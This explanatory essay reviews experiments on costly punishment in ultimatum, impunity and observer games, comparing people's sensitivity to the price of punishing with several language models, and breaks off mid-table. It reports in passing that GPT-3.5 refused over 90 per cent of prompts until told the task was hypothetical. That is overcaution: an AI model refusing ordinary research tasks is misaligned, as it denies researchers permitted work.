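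The convex game does not separate price from provocation, however. A worse offer is still cheaper to shrink.

### What a bigger pie can test

Economists have often said that fairness becomes more expensive as the stakes rise. Lester Telser put this in terms of the law of demand, saying that people buy less fairness as its price goes up. By "price" he meant the whole sum that a responder gives up by rejecting an offer. For an offer of the same share, the price of each dollar taken from the proposer doesn't change with the size of the pie. So if people reject less often when the pie is bigger, they are declining to buy a larger amount of punishment at the same unit price, not moving along a demand curve for punishment.

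Theories disagree about whether higher stakes should make responders less likely to reject unequal offers. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, multiplying every sum by 1,000 multiplies both the responder's earnings and the gap between the two players' earnings by 1,000, so whoever rejects 20 out of 100 also rejects 20,000 out of 100,000. The economist Matthew Rabin's model predicts that responders will accept the same unequal split if the pie is large enough. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, explain that in his model the satisfaction of repaying unkindness has an upper limit, while the satisfaction from money has none.

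Suppose spoiling an unfair deal is worth 500 rupees to a responder, however large the deal. Offered a fifth of the pie, she rejects when the pie is 200 rupees, which costs her 40, and when it is 2,000 rupees, which costs her 400. She accepts when it is 20,000 rupees, because rejecting would cost her 4,000. The price of rejecting is the same each time, at 0.25 rupees for every rupee the proposer loses. High stakes can therefore reveal a limit on the total someone will sacrifice, as distinct from a cut-off price.

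### A month's spending in Java

Researchers can afford very large stakes only where wages are low. In Cameron's *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, students at Gadjah Mada University in Indonesia played in 1994 for up to 200,000 rupiah (about 100 US dollars), three times what the average participant spent in a month. Each student played two rounds with different partners, the first for 5,000 rupiah and the second for 5,000, 40,000 or 200,000, depending on the session.

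| Pie in the second round (rupiah) | Pairs | Average offer | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29 | 40% | 69% |
| 40,000 | 35 | 45% | 91% |
| 200,000 | 37 | 42% | 90% |

Part of the rise in acceptances may come from better offers, so Cameron compared responders who were offered the same share of the pie. She found them about 17 percentage points more likely to accept at 200,000 rupiah than at 5,000. Her regression implies that raising the offered share by 15 percentage points would have had the same effect as this forty-fold increase in stakes.

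The evidence for even that effect is weak. A one-sided test for an increase gave a p-value of 0.045, and a test for any difference in acceptance between the three pies gave 0.18.

One man turned down an offer of 41,000 rupiah, roughly what he spent in a month, to deprive a stranger of 159,000. But Cameron could learn little about how people respond to very low offers at high stakes, because only three of the 37 proposers with 200,000 rupiah to divide offered less than 20 per cent.

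Cameron also had 40 pairs play for imaginary money. These responders were 23 to 26 percentage points less likely to accept a given share than people playing a first round for real money, and raising the imaginary sum from 5,000 to 200,000 rupiah made no significant difference. A language model never spends the money it wins in such a game, so its rejections may be more like those of people playing for imaginary money than those of people playing for real money.

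Other experiments also found a modest effect of stakes. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe one by Slonim and Roth in Slovakia, where the sum to be divided was worth 2.5, 12.5 or 62.5 hours' wages and everybody played ten times with different partners. Responders rejected 17.1, 12.1 and 8.8 per cent of offers respectively, so rejections halved while the sum grew 25-fold. Straub and Murnighan asked 45 people for the smallest offer they would accept. The average was 20 per cent for sums between 10 and 100 dollars, 16.6 per cent for an imaginary 1,000 dollars and 10.5 per cent for an imaginary million. Taken literally, the last figure means that people would on average turn down anything below 105,000 dollars, though they would probably accept less if the money were real.

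### A year's pay in Meghalaya

For *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues ran the game in eight villages in Meghalaya, north-east India, with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The smallest stake was worth 1.6 hours of work and the largest 1,600 hours, or close to a year's income. They also worded the instructions to encourage low offers, so that responders would have some to reject.

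Andersen and colleagues found that responders were less likely to reject the same share when the stakes were high, and that rejection rates approached zero. Proposers offered a smaller share, though a larger sum, each time the stakes rose. By itself, this should have produced more rejections, since smaller shares are more insulting and cheaper to punish.

A blog summary of the paper, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), gives the figures for the two largest pies. Responders rejected more than a quarter of offers when the pie was worth about a month's income, but only one of 24 when it was worth about a year's. Refusing a fifth of the pie would have meant giving up about 32 hours' pay in the first case and about 320 in the second. Evidently many people were willing to lose several days' pay to punish a stingy proposer, but very few were willing to lose two months' pay.

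This is the best evidence that human anger at an unfair offer has a limit. It also counts against the idea that most people who reject unfair offers follow a fixed rule, since someone whose rule was to refuse less than a quarter of the pie would do so in every version of the game. But with only 24 decisions, the true rejection rate at the highest stakes could be as high as about 20 per cent. The group figures also do not show where any one person's limit lies.

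Cost may not be the only reason people stopped rejecting. When the pie grows, the proposer's loss from a rejection grows as fast as the responder's. A villager who refused 4,000 rupees out of 20,000 would also have taken 16,000 from another villager, and some may have thought that too harsh for a stingy offer. The students at Chapman who could remove only multiples of 50 tokens may have held back for the same reason. To find out whether cost or harshness stopped the villagers, an experimenter would have to raise the responder's cost while keeping the proposer's loss the same, which would raise the price of each rupee removed.

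### When the proposer loses nothing

The impunity game raises the price of punishment to its limit. The proposer offers a split, but if the responder rejects it, she loses her share and the proposer keeps his. Refusing 20 out of 100 costs her 20 and leaves him with 80. The offer is as insulting as in the ultimatum game, so comparing the two games is a way to tell Dora from Emil.

Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found that responders in an impunity game rejected unfair offers 30 to 40 per cent of the time, although the proposer kept their share and every rejection widened the gap in earnings. Responders rejected about as often in a private version, where they could not show the proposer their anger by refusing.

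Inequality aversion cannot explain rejections that harm only the rejecter, and neither can a wish to repay unkindness, because the proposer loses nothing. Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that emotions such as anger work as a commitment device. On this account, people treat you better if they know that you refuse bad deals even at your own expense. You can earn that reputation only by refusing reliably, and someone who weighs each offer will often find that accepting leaves them better off. Anger makes you disregard the immediate consequences, so you refuse even when nobody is watching and the refusal achieves nothing.

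In *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game* (Takagishi, Takahashi and colleagues, 2009), 15 people played ten rounds as responders in a brain scanner. The responders rejected about 45 per cent of unfair offers, and the right anterior insula, which researchers associate with disgust, was active when they did. Takagishi and colleagues read this as a sign of emotion. The insula is active in many other situations, so the scans add little evidence of emotion beyond the choices themselves.

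Other researchers have found far fewer rejections. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, point out that earlier experimenters often supplied the unfair offers themselves, so responders may have doubted that a real proposer stood to gain or lose. Proposers who know which of the two games they are playing also behave differently in each, which changes what responders expect.

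Buskens and colleagues avoided both difficulties. In ten sessions with 14 to 18 people each, half of them responders, everyone played 24 rounds of each game with changing partners. Proposers could offer only an equal split or 20 out of 100. Only the responders knew which game they were playing. They rejected 33.3 per cent of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 per cent in the impunity game.

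Since the offers were the same in both games, these two figures are in effect two points on a demand curve for punishing the same offence. At one point the price of punishment is 0.25, and at the other the responder can't harm the proposer at any price. Rejections fell by about four fifths when they no longer affected the proposer.

The responders also said they were angrier about unfair offers in the impunity game, where they rejected less. Electrodes on their faces picked up frowning at unfair offers, but frowning did not predict who would reject. Buskens and colleagues conclude that people reject unfair offers to reciprocate the proposer's unfairness and restore equality, not out of anger.

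That conclusion may go too far. Even in the impunity game, the average anger rating was only 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, between "a little" and "moderately". The experiment shows that people can set mild annoyance aside when acting on it is pointless, but it is weaker evidence about rage. Participants also moved back and forth between the two games, which would have made it easy to notice that rejecting an impunity offer was pointless.

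In *Gender Identification and Stake Size Effects in the Impunity Game*, Doñate-Buendía, Bejarano and García-Gallego (2023) asked 596 people online whether they would accept a fifth of 5 or 10 euros in an impunity game. The share who said they would refuse was 12.4 per cent, which falls between these extremes. Doubling the sum made no significant difference, but this is a weak test of stake size because both sums were small. The participants had no real partner and earned a chance in a prize draw whatever they answered, so they lost nothing by refusing.

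### Punishment at any price, or something else?

Rejecting an offer in an impunity game can seem like the clearest case of punishment that ignores price, because the responder gives up money without reducing the proposer's payoff. If she gives up 20 and does zero harm, the price per unit of harm has no finite value, so one might say that her cut-off price is infinite.

The demand curve for punishment measures how much harm people pay to inflict, and a responder in an impunity game inflicts none whether she accepts or refuses. If she understands the rules and knows that the proposer will never learn of her decision, she cannot be trying to hurt him. Someone who only wanted to hurt him would take the money. Private rejections are therefore better described as something other than punishment, such as a refusal to take part in an unfair deal.

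The public version is harder to classify because a proposer who learns that somebody preferred nothing to his offer may feel ashamed, and the responder may want him to. That would be punishment, but its effect isn't measured in money. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* reports that some people rejected unfair offers in private and significantly more did so in public. The extra rejections could reflect a wish to send a message or a concern for one's own reputation.

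Doñate-Buendía and colleagues also asked their responders about every other possible split. Between 27 and 32 per cent said they would refuse an offer of the entire sum, which can't be punishment for stinginess. Some may have answered carelessly because they had nothing at stake, but others may have disliked lopsided splits even in their own favour.

The results from Meghalaya are also hard for the commitment theory to explain. If anger makes people disregard the consequences of refusing, responders should have rejected a bad offer as readily when the pie was worth a year's income as when it was worth a month's. A defender could reply that anger overrides small losses but not large ones, because a reputation for stubbornness has limited value. That is plausible, but it means that angry people still consider how much they lose by refusing.

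These private refusals make it harder to measure how people respond to the price of punishment using ultimatum games. Someone who would refuse 20 out of 100 even if it did the proposer no harm will also refuse it whether the price is 0.25, 1 or 4. Such people make the desire to harm others look less sensitive to price than it is. They could account for up to a fifth of ultimatum rejections based on Buskens and colleagues' figures, and probably for many more based on those of Yamagishi and colleagues. Experimenters can estimate their share only by including a condition in which refusing doesn't affect the proposer's payoff. This test also works on AI agents.

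## Liu and colleagues: four language models compared with 1,017 people

Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on a language model by describing the game in text and asking for a decision. Hao Liu and colleagues at two Beijing universities did this with four models and gave 1,017 people the same choices. Their preprint, *Outraged AI*, came out in October 2025. An earlier version, *Prompted to Feel, Primed to Punish*, reports 429,980 responses, compared with 796,100 decisions in *Outraged AI*. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models responded less to the cost of punishing than people did. Their figures support this strongly for one of the models and only weakly for another.

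### Sixty rounds as an observer

Each participant played an observer. In every round, two other players had earned 30 points together, and one of them, the divider, had split the points. The observer received 10 points and could either accept the split and keep all 10, or pay to cut the divider's earnings to zero. The other player, the receiver, kept his share either way. This is third-party punishment, because the offence does not harm the punisher.

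The 60 rounds covered every combination of six splits, from 15:15 to 20:10 in the divider's favour, and ten costs, from 0 to 9 points. They came in random order, each with new players. A computer set the split and the cost separately, so punishing an unfair split cost the observer no less than punishing a fair one, unlike in the ultimatum game.

The people were Chinese-speaking adults, about 24 years old on average, and took part online. A point was worth 0.01 yuan, so someone who never punished earned 6 yuan over the whole experiment, less than one US dollar. The most expensive punishment cost just over one US cent.

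Liu and colleagues then built 1,017 agents on each of four models, one agent for each person. GPT-3.5 and o3-mini come from OpenAI, and V3 and R1 come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. o3-mini and R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Each agent received a description of its human counterpart, with age, sex, home city and questionnaire scores for traits such as sensitivity to injustice.

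People and agents also rated their feelings twice a round, after seeing the split and after deciding. They rated valence (how pleasant the feeling was) and arousal (how strong it was), each from −100 to 100.

### Low prices and no partial punishment

The price of punishment in this game is the observer's cost divided by the divider's share. The highest price was 0.6, when the observer paid 9 points to destroy 15, and it applied only to equal splits. The price reached at most 0.56 for a 16:14 split and 0.45 for a 20:10 split. Because no price exceeded 0.6, an agent that punished in every round could still have a cut-off price of 0.7. Other experiments tested higher prices, up to 1.20 in Anderson and Putterman's and 4 in Carpenter's.

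As in the standard ultimatum game, punishment was all or nothing. If a divider kept 16 points, one more than half, the observer could take all 16 or none.

Punishment also never narrowed the gap between the divider and the receiver. After a 16:14 split it widened the gap from 2 points to 14, and after a 20:10 split it left the gap at 10, with the receiver now ahead. An observer who only wanted those two players to end up equal would therefore never punish, even for free. She might still punish because she disliked earning less than the divider, who had at least 15 points to her 10.

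Every punishment of a given split destroys the same amount, so the demand curve here is the share of rounds in which observers punish at each price.

### Four models, four demand curves

Liu and colleagues fitted a regression with a separate estimate for every combination of group, split and cost. Adding its coefficients gives the percentage of rounds in which each group punished.

| Split | Cost | Price | People | GPT-3.5 | o3-mini | V3 | R1 |
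|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:15 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| 15:15 | 9 | 0.60 | 7 | 57 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 16:14 | 0 | 0 | 39 | 70 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| 16:14 | 5 | 0.31 | 13 | 83 | 58 | 90 | 86 |
| 16:14 | 9 | 0.56 | 9 | 89 | 35 | 92 | 85 |
| 20:10 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 20:10 | 5 | 0.25 | 59 | 98 | 89 | 100 | 94 |
| 20:10 | 9 | 0.45 | 32 | 99 | 82 | 100 | 90 |

People punished more when the split was more unfair and less when punishing cost more. Between costs of 1 and 9 points, the elasticity of their punishment was about −0.4 for the 20:10 split and −0.7 for the 17:13 split. Both are inelastic, as was demand at low prices in Anderson and Putterman's experiment.

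When punishment was free, o3-mini, V3 and R1 rarely punished the equal 15:15 split but punished the 16:14 split nearly every time. People's punishment only doubled between those two splits and kept rising as the splits got worse. Liu and colleagues describe the models' pattern as a threshold, with near-certain punishment of any unfairness.

V3 fits this description best. It punished every split of 17:13 or worse in more than 99 per cent of rounds, whatever the cost. R1 comes close, since its punishment rate for the same splits never fell far below 90 per cent.

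o3-mini does not fit nearly as well. Its punishment of the 16:14 split dropped from 99 per cent when it was free to 35 per cent at a cost of 9 points. Between costs of 1 and 9 the elasticity was −0.43, almost the same as people's −0.46 for that split. For the 20:10 split it was only −0.07, against −0.40 for people. o3-mini therefore gave up punishing small offences when that became expensive but mostly went on punishing larger ones, the same trade-off that Egas and Riedl found in people.

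GPT-3.5 punished the equal split in about half of all rounds, and it punished the 16:14 split more often when doing so cost more. This makes its choices hard to interpret as demand for punishing unfairness.

Punishment rates can also understate how much an agent responds to cost. If an agent would punish a 20:10 split in 99.7 per cent of rounds when punishing is free, some reluctance to pay will barely lower that rate.

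Liu and colleagues' main regression uses the logarithm of the odds of punishment, where the odds are the number of punishments for each acceptance. Raising the cost by one standard deviation (about 2.9 points) lowers this logarithm by 0.81 for people and by 1.01 for o3-mini. So o3-mini responded to cost at least as strongly as people did, but it was much more likely to punish to begin with. The drop for R1 is 0.97, but this estimate is less certain because another of their regressions puts R1's response at less than half of o3-mini's.

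### What the cost scores measure

Liu and colleagues base their claim about emotion and cost mainly on a different measure. They first trained XGBoost, a machine-learning program that combines many small decision trees, to predict whether an observer would punish in each round. The program used the unfairness of the split, the cost of punishing, and the valence and arousal that the observer reported after seeing the split. They trained it separately on the people and on each model's agents, and it correctly predicted 77 per cent of the people's decisions and between 88 and 99 per cent of the agents'.

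They then used SHAP, which divides each prediction into the amounts that the four factors contributed, some towards punishment and some away from it. They divided each amount by the total size of all four to get its share. For each participant, they averaged the size of the cost share over the 60 rounds and multiplied this average by the correlation between the cost and its share. A negative result means that higher costs discouraged punishment. They calculated the emotion score in much the same way from valence and arousal, setting the signs so that a positive score means stronger negative feelings went with more punishment.

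| | Average share of cost | Correlation with actual cost | Cost score | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.307 | −0.93 | −0.286 | 0.189 |
| o3-mini | 0.267 | −0.86 | −0.229 | 0.567 |
| R1 | 0.206 | −0.89 | −0.182 | 0.556 |
| V3 | 0.112 | −0.81 | −0.091 | 0.444 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.277 | 0.51 | +0.142 | 0.079 |

Cost mattered nearly as much to GPT-3.5's choices as to people's, but in the wrong direction.

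These scores measure how much of the explanation belongs to cost, so unlike elasticities, they shrink when something else matters more. Suppose that in one round cost pushes two observers away from punishing by the same amount, 1 unit. For the first observer, unfairness contributes 1 and the two feelings 0.5 each, so the total is 3 and cost's share is a third. For the second, unfairness also contributes 1 but the feelings contribute 2 each, so the total is 6 and cost's share is a sixth. The second observer's cost score would be half the first's, although both respond to cost equally. This may partly explain the low cost scores of o3-mini and R1, whose emotion scores are about three times people's.

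The effects of emotion and cost are also harder to compare in the models than in people. People rated their feelings about the split before they learned the cost, but the agents received the split and the cost in the same message and gave their ratings and decision in a single line. V3's valence ratings fell by about 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in cost, and R1's fell by about 0.10, so these two models' emotion scores include some of the effect of cost.

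### Asking for a report of feelings

In a second study, Liu and colleagues tested whether reporting feelings changes decisions. The agents played the same 60 rounds without any question about feelings. A new group of 76 people played five rounds without the question, then ten with it, then five more without it.

Asking people to report their feelings roughly doubled the odds that they would punish, and the effect on o3-mini was about as large. The same request multiplied R1's odds by more than 5, V3's by almost 11, and GPT-3.5's by well over 100. In people, the increase persisted in the last five rounds, when they were no longer asked about their feelings.

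People always answered the question in the middle of the session, so they might have punished more just because they had been playing for a while. To check this, another 66 people solved simple sums in the middle rounds and clicked the answers on the same kind of grid. Their punishment did not increase. The difference between the two groups was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the test treated 1,420 decisions by 142 people as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Liu and colleagues report this check only for people, so it is unclear whether another request for numbers would also have made the models punish more.

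Asking about feelings also weakened the models' response to cost. With the question, each extra point of cost lowered the log-odds of punishing by 0.34 instead of 0.37 for o3-mini, 0.14 instead of 0.35 for R1, and 0.02 instead of 0.13 for V3.

When R1 was not asked to rate its feelings first, it responded to cost almost exactly as much as o3-mini. Asking for the rating cut R1's response to cost by more than half. Companies that use a language model to make decisions do not usually ask it to rate its mood first, so the results without the question are probably the better guide for them. In those results, two of the four models clearly responded to cost.

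### An emotion-like state or a learned answer

Liu and colleagues' two interpretations of their findings are in some tension. They argue that the effect of the reports points to "an intermediate emotional state rather than a fixed rule-based policy". They also say that the near all-or-none punishment resembles a "correct-answer" bias, in which models have learned that one should punish unfairness and barely adjust to the circumstances.

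One piece of evidence for an emotional state is that, after unfair splits, people and models that reported more negative feelings punished more. This correlation was stronger for o3-mini (−0.73), R1 (−0.62) and V3 (−0.44) than for people (−0.19), and weakest for GPT-3.5 (−0.10). The three newer models also reported that their feelings improved more after punishing than after accepting, as people would if punishing were satisfying.

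Asking for a report had the smallest effect on o3-mini, followed in increasing order by R1, V3 and GPT-3.5. This is the reverse of what we would expect if the reports strengthened an emotion that already drove the choice, because the effect should then be largest in the models with the closest link between emotion and punishment. Reasoning models may already deal with the emotional side of the situation while working through the problem, so that the question adds little. If so, the size of the effect can't tell us how emotional a model's decisions are.

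A simpler explanation is that a language model produces its answer piece by piece, and what it has already written influences what comes next. An agent that has just written a strongly negative valence is continuing a text in which someone is upset, and punishing is the natural next step. This requires no lasting emotional state. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, found that adding emotion to descriptions of moral situations shifted models' judgments, sometimes enough to reverse a verdict. Negative emotions led models to judge actions less acceptable, and positive emotions led them to judge actions more acceptable. This shows that emotional text can change a model's decision, which both explanations predict.

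Liu and colleagues also found that as the cost of punishment rose, emotion influenced people's decisions less but the reasoning models' decisions more. They call this reversal a new "mechanistic signature", but it could arise because punishment rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. When punishment was free, o3-mini punished almost every unequal split, so emotion could make little difference. It accepted more of them at higher costs, which left more variation for emotion to explain. People punished often but not always when it was free and seldom when it was expensive, so emotion had less room to affect their decisions as the cost rose.

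R1's written reasoning contained about 70 per cent more words associated with anger when the agent went on to punish than when it accepted. Punishing in one round was also followed by more negative language in the next and then by more punishment, a pattern that did not occur in people. The players changed every round, so this could not be growing anger at one particular player. A model that can see its earlier answers may also just continue in the same way.

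The learned-answer account fits V3 well. V3 treated a divider who kept 17 points the same as one who kept 20, and the cost of punishing made almost no difference. But a strong wish to punish that stopped only at some price above 0.53 would look the same over this range of prices. The account fits o3-mini badly, because a rule of punishing every unequal split does not explain why it left most 16:14 splits unpunished when punishing cost 9 points. A single explanation of how language models punish therefore seems unlikely to be right, even for these four.

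### What the prompts told the agents

The instructions may partly explain the jump between 15:15 and 16:14. They told the agents that giving the receiver exactly 15 might be fair and that "Other allocations are not absolutely fair." An agent that took this literally and believed that unfair players deserve punishment would behave much like V3. People read similar instructions and still punished the 16:14 split in only 39 per cent of free rounds, but models may follow such hints more strictly than people do.

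Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, give some reason to suspect that the instructions influenced the models' choices. They found that several leading models, when told to be fair, tended to favour improving collective welfare over distributing benefits equally. Punishment in this game destroys at least 15 points and benefits nobody else, so a model with that idea of fairness would have accepted every split. However, the models in their study were dividing resources themselves, not judging someone else's division.

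The example that showed agents how to format their answers is a more serious problem. In it, an agent reports a valence of −33, punishes, and then reports a valence of 24. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern of emotion and punishment in the three newer models. The instructions without the question about feelings also used punishment as their example. Both examples could have pushed all the agents towards punishing, although o3-mini, V3 and R1 did not simply copy them, since they accepted most equal splits. Testing the agents with an example in which the agent accepts would show how much the choice of example mattered.

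GPT-3.5 received an extra message because, without it, the model refused to answer more than 90 per cent of the time. The message described GPT-3.5 as a fictional participant in "a hypothetical task with no real consequences". This could plausibly lead a model to ignore the cost of punishing, so GPT-3.5's odd response to cost can't be compared directly with the other models' responses.

### Personas and points without value

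Liu and colleagues instructed each agent to forget that it was an AI and to answer as the person described to it. Its choices therefore reflect the model's prediction of how that person would punish, which may differ from how the model would punish when acting for a company.

Liu and colleagues ran the agents again without the persona descriptions and got nearly the same rates of punishment overall. The largest change was in o3-mini, which punished in 75 per cent of rounds without a description and 68 per cent with one, compared with 35 per cent for people. The personas therefore did not cause the models' high rates of punishment.

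The personas affected how much cost mattered. Without them, the average share of cost in the predictions rose from 0.27 to 0.44 for o3-mini and from 0.21 to 0.27 for R1, but fell slightly for V3. People's share was 0.31, so without a persona, o3-mini's decisions depended more on cost, relative to the other factors, than people's did. The finding that all four models gave cost less weight than people did therefore holds only for agents playing a described person.

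The personas also make the sample look larger than it is. Punishment rates had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points among the people but only 3 among V3's 1,017 agents, because the agents were all the same model with different descriptions. The very small p-values in the comparison establish that V3 differs from this group of people under these instructions, but the result is less reliable than one from 1,017 separate models would be.

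Points have no value for a language model, although the models were told that the game's earnings would be paid out. Some of the difference between people and models could therefore come from real versus imaginary stakes, a distinction that also mattered in Cameron's experiment. But the real stakes were tiny, and people still cut back sharply to save about a cent. They may have treated the points as a score worth protecting, which the models could have done too. Liu and colleagues did not include a group of people playing for points alone, which would have helped to settle this.

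### Four models from 2024 and 2025

In June and July 2025, Liu and colleagues tested the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, the January 2025 version of o3-mini, and DeepSeek's V3 from March 2025 and R1 from May 2025. OpenAI began rolling out its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, and DeepSeek is now on its V4 series.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models develop somewhat as children do, starting with rigid emotional responses and gradually learning to weigh costs. If so, newer models should respond to price more like people, but the four models do not show this pattern. Of the three released in 2025, o3-mini is the oldest and has the cost score closest to people's, while V3, which came out two months later, hardly responded to cost. The clearer division is between the two reasoning models and the two others, but with only two of each, it could easily reflect differences between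 companies or training methods instead.

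## Other tests of punishment by language models

*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and 54 people in a game very similar to the one in *Outraged AI*. DeepSeek-V3 again disregarded the cost of punishing, which had been that study's clearest result. Most other studies that let language models punish have kept the price fixed.

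### Five models as observers

In Zhou and colleagues' study, a divider kept between 15 and 20 of 30 dollars. An observer with 10 dollars could then pay between 0 and 10 dollars to wipe out what the divider had kept. People and agents each made 60 of these decisions. Each agent had a written profile giving its age, job, income and personality scores.

At the highest cost, the observer gives up her whole payment, so the price is 0.50 if the divider kept 20 dollars and 0.67 if he kept 15. The price is always below 1, and punishment is again all or nothing.

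Zhou and colleagues chart the punishment rates but do not fit a demand curve. People punished less often when the split was fairer and when punishing cost more. DeepSeek-V3 punished more than any other model, and its high rate of punishing unfair splits changed little with cost. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o came closest to people. They punished unfair splits, left fair ones alone and responded somewhat to cost, though they punished the worst splits more often than people did. LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from Meta, punished often, but its rate varied less with the severity of the offence or the cost of punishing. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, rarely punished, and neither the split nor the cost made much difference.

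Zhou and colleagues write in their summary that agents "respond systematically" to unfairness and cost. By their own description, this is true of only two of the five models, and only partly true of those two for cost.

Qwen-2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 both have flat demand curves, Qwen's near the bottom of the scale and DeepSeek's near the top. Elasticity would be close to zero for both, so it has to be read together with the level of punishment. Qwen's curve is also hard to interpret because a model that punishes in only a few rounds has little room to cut back.

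### How much the second study adds

Two studies have now found the same result for DeepSeek-V3, but the second used nearly the same conditions. Its instructions and sample answer nudged the agents towards punishing in the same way, and the agents again had to rate their feelings before deciding, a step that weakened V3's response to cost in *Outraged AI*. The second study also appears to be another version of *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities*, which reports the same result for DeepSeek-V3, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

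GPT-3.5 usually did not punish equal splits in Zhou and colleagues' game but often punished them in *Outraged AI*. The extra message GPT-3.5 received in *Outraged AI* may explain the difference, since the instructions Zhou and colleagues published contain nothing like it.

DeepSeek-V3 did respond to money in another part of the study, where Zhou and colleagues asked the agents how willing they were to volunteer, donate, recycle and so on, with and without a financial incentive. Only V3 and GPT-4o became more willing in all six situations when offered the incentive, though their willingness rose less than people's. The agents were only rating imaginary behaviour, but the results suggest that V3's flat curve reflects how it treats unfair splits in this game, not a general inability to take money into account.

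The agents' profiles may also affect how much they punish. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) simulated a human experiment on whether punishing wrongdoers makes a person seem trustworthy. GPT-4o agents without distinct profiles punished every time, and their punishment rates varied as people's do only when profiles were added.

### Reasons that fit either choice

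Zhou and colleagues also asked some agents to explain their decisions. They showed one GPT-3.5 agent, which had the profile of a 42-year-old courier, the most unfair split at four costs of punishment.

| Cost to the agent | Price | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dollars | 0 | Punish |
| 2 dollars | 0.10 | Accept |
| 5 dollars | 0.25 | Punish |
| 10 dollars | 0.50 | Accept |

When punishing cost 2 dollars, the agent wrote that punishing did not seem fully warranted and that it wanted to save money. At 5 dollars it wrote "I value fairness enough to accept the cost". A person with a cut-off price would switch only once as the price rose, from punishing to accepting.

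These four answers do not show that the model ignores price, because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose an agent punishes 70 per cent of the time when punishment costs 2 dollars and 50 per cent of the time when it costs 5. This agent responds to price, but a researcher who asks once at each price will see it accept at 2 dollars and punish at 5 dollars 15 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.5). To measure an agent's demand curve, a researcher has to ask the same question many times at each price.

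The models' explanations are a poor guide to what drives their choices. Zhou and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the same 18:12 split under two profiles, with punishment costing 5 dollars. One profile was a well-paid doctor with high scores for altruism and moral identity, and the other was a poorly paid civil servant with low scores for altruism and agreeableness. V3 punished with both profiles, but attributed the doctor's choice to altruism and a sense of justice, and the civil servant's to low agreeableness and high neuroticism. GPT-4o also punished with both, and said that this would encourage fairer splits in later rounds, although the players changed every round. These are a few selected examples, but they show that a model can make the same choice as very different characters and give a reason that fits each one.

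### One token to remove three

In most other tests, language models play a public goods game in which each token spent on punishment removes three from the target. The three invented punishers, Anna, Ben and Carl, all remove 6 tokens on these terms, although they react quite differently when the cost or impact changes. An experiment with one price gives only one point on the demand curve, which is not enough to distinguish them.

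Comparing studies doesn't isolate the effect of price on punishment, because the models, the instructions and the size of the offences also differ. Within a study, targets free ride to different degrees, but that variation shows how punishment responds to provocation, not to price.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) fixed the price of punishment at one third in their main experiment. Group members could spend one token to remove three from another member or to give another member one. They based the design on a human experiment in which people gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. No model gave more punishments than rewards. The ratio of punishments to rewards was 0.88 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting (run only once), 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.00 for GPT-4o.

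These ratios do not show how often the models punished, since 1 punishment with 20 rewards and 10 punishments with 200 rewards both give 0.05. They do show that DeepSeek-V3 is more punitive in some settings than in others. It used about 20 rewards for each punishment here, whereas the same model family punished almost every unfair split as an observer. Here it had fewer serious offences to punish, because none of its agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer out of 20, and it could also use rewards to influence the group.

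Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried two other sets of terms, in single runs with two models. A token spent on punishment removed one token in the first, and three tokens removed three in the second, so the price was 1 in both. These terms would distinguish Anna, Ben and Carl, but the results cover only contributions, free riding and the choice of group, not how much punishment the agents bought. Llama-3.3-70B's contributions hardly changed, at 18.8 and 18.5 tokens compared with 18.7 at the original price. This does not necessarily mean that the price had no effect on its willingness to punish, because its groups had no free riders and so little reason to punish.

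An agent may also mention the price of punishment without being influenced by it. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), a DeepSeek agent punished a player who had contributed 10 tokens while others gave 12 to 15. It described paying 1 token to remove 3 as "a worthwhile investment", but it also cited advice on punishment in its instructions, which another model had written after an earlier game. Madmoun and Lahlou think the agent applied a rule mechanically. Only changing the price could show whether the agent would have stopped calling punishment worthwhile.

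### Teo: punishment that does not help

In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Groups of four agents played ten rounds, and each agent had 20 tokens per round. In the version with punishment, each agent could assign 0 to 10 points to every other member, and each point cost 1 token and removed 3. The agents could choose how much to punish, but the price was always one third of a token for each token removed.

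In comparable human experiments, the option to punish raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, from roughly 3 to 15. In Teo's groups, contributions fell slightly at every group size. The table also gives his two measures of whom the agents punished and why. The first is the extra punishment a member received for each extra token they contributed, so a positive number means that generous members were punished more. The second is the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

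| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed | Correlation of punishment received and then given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
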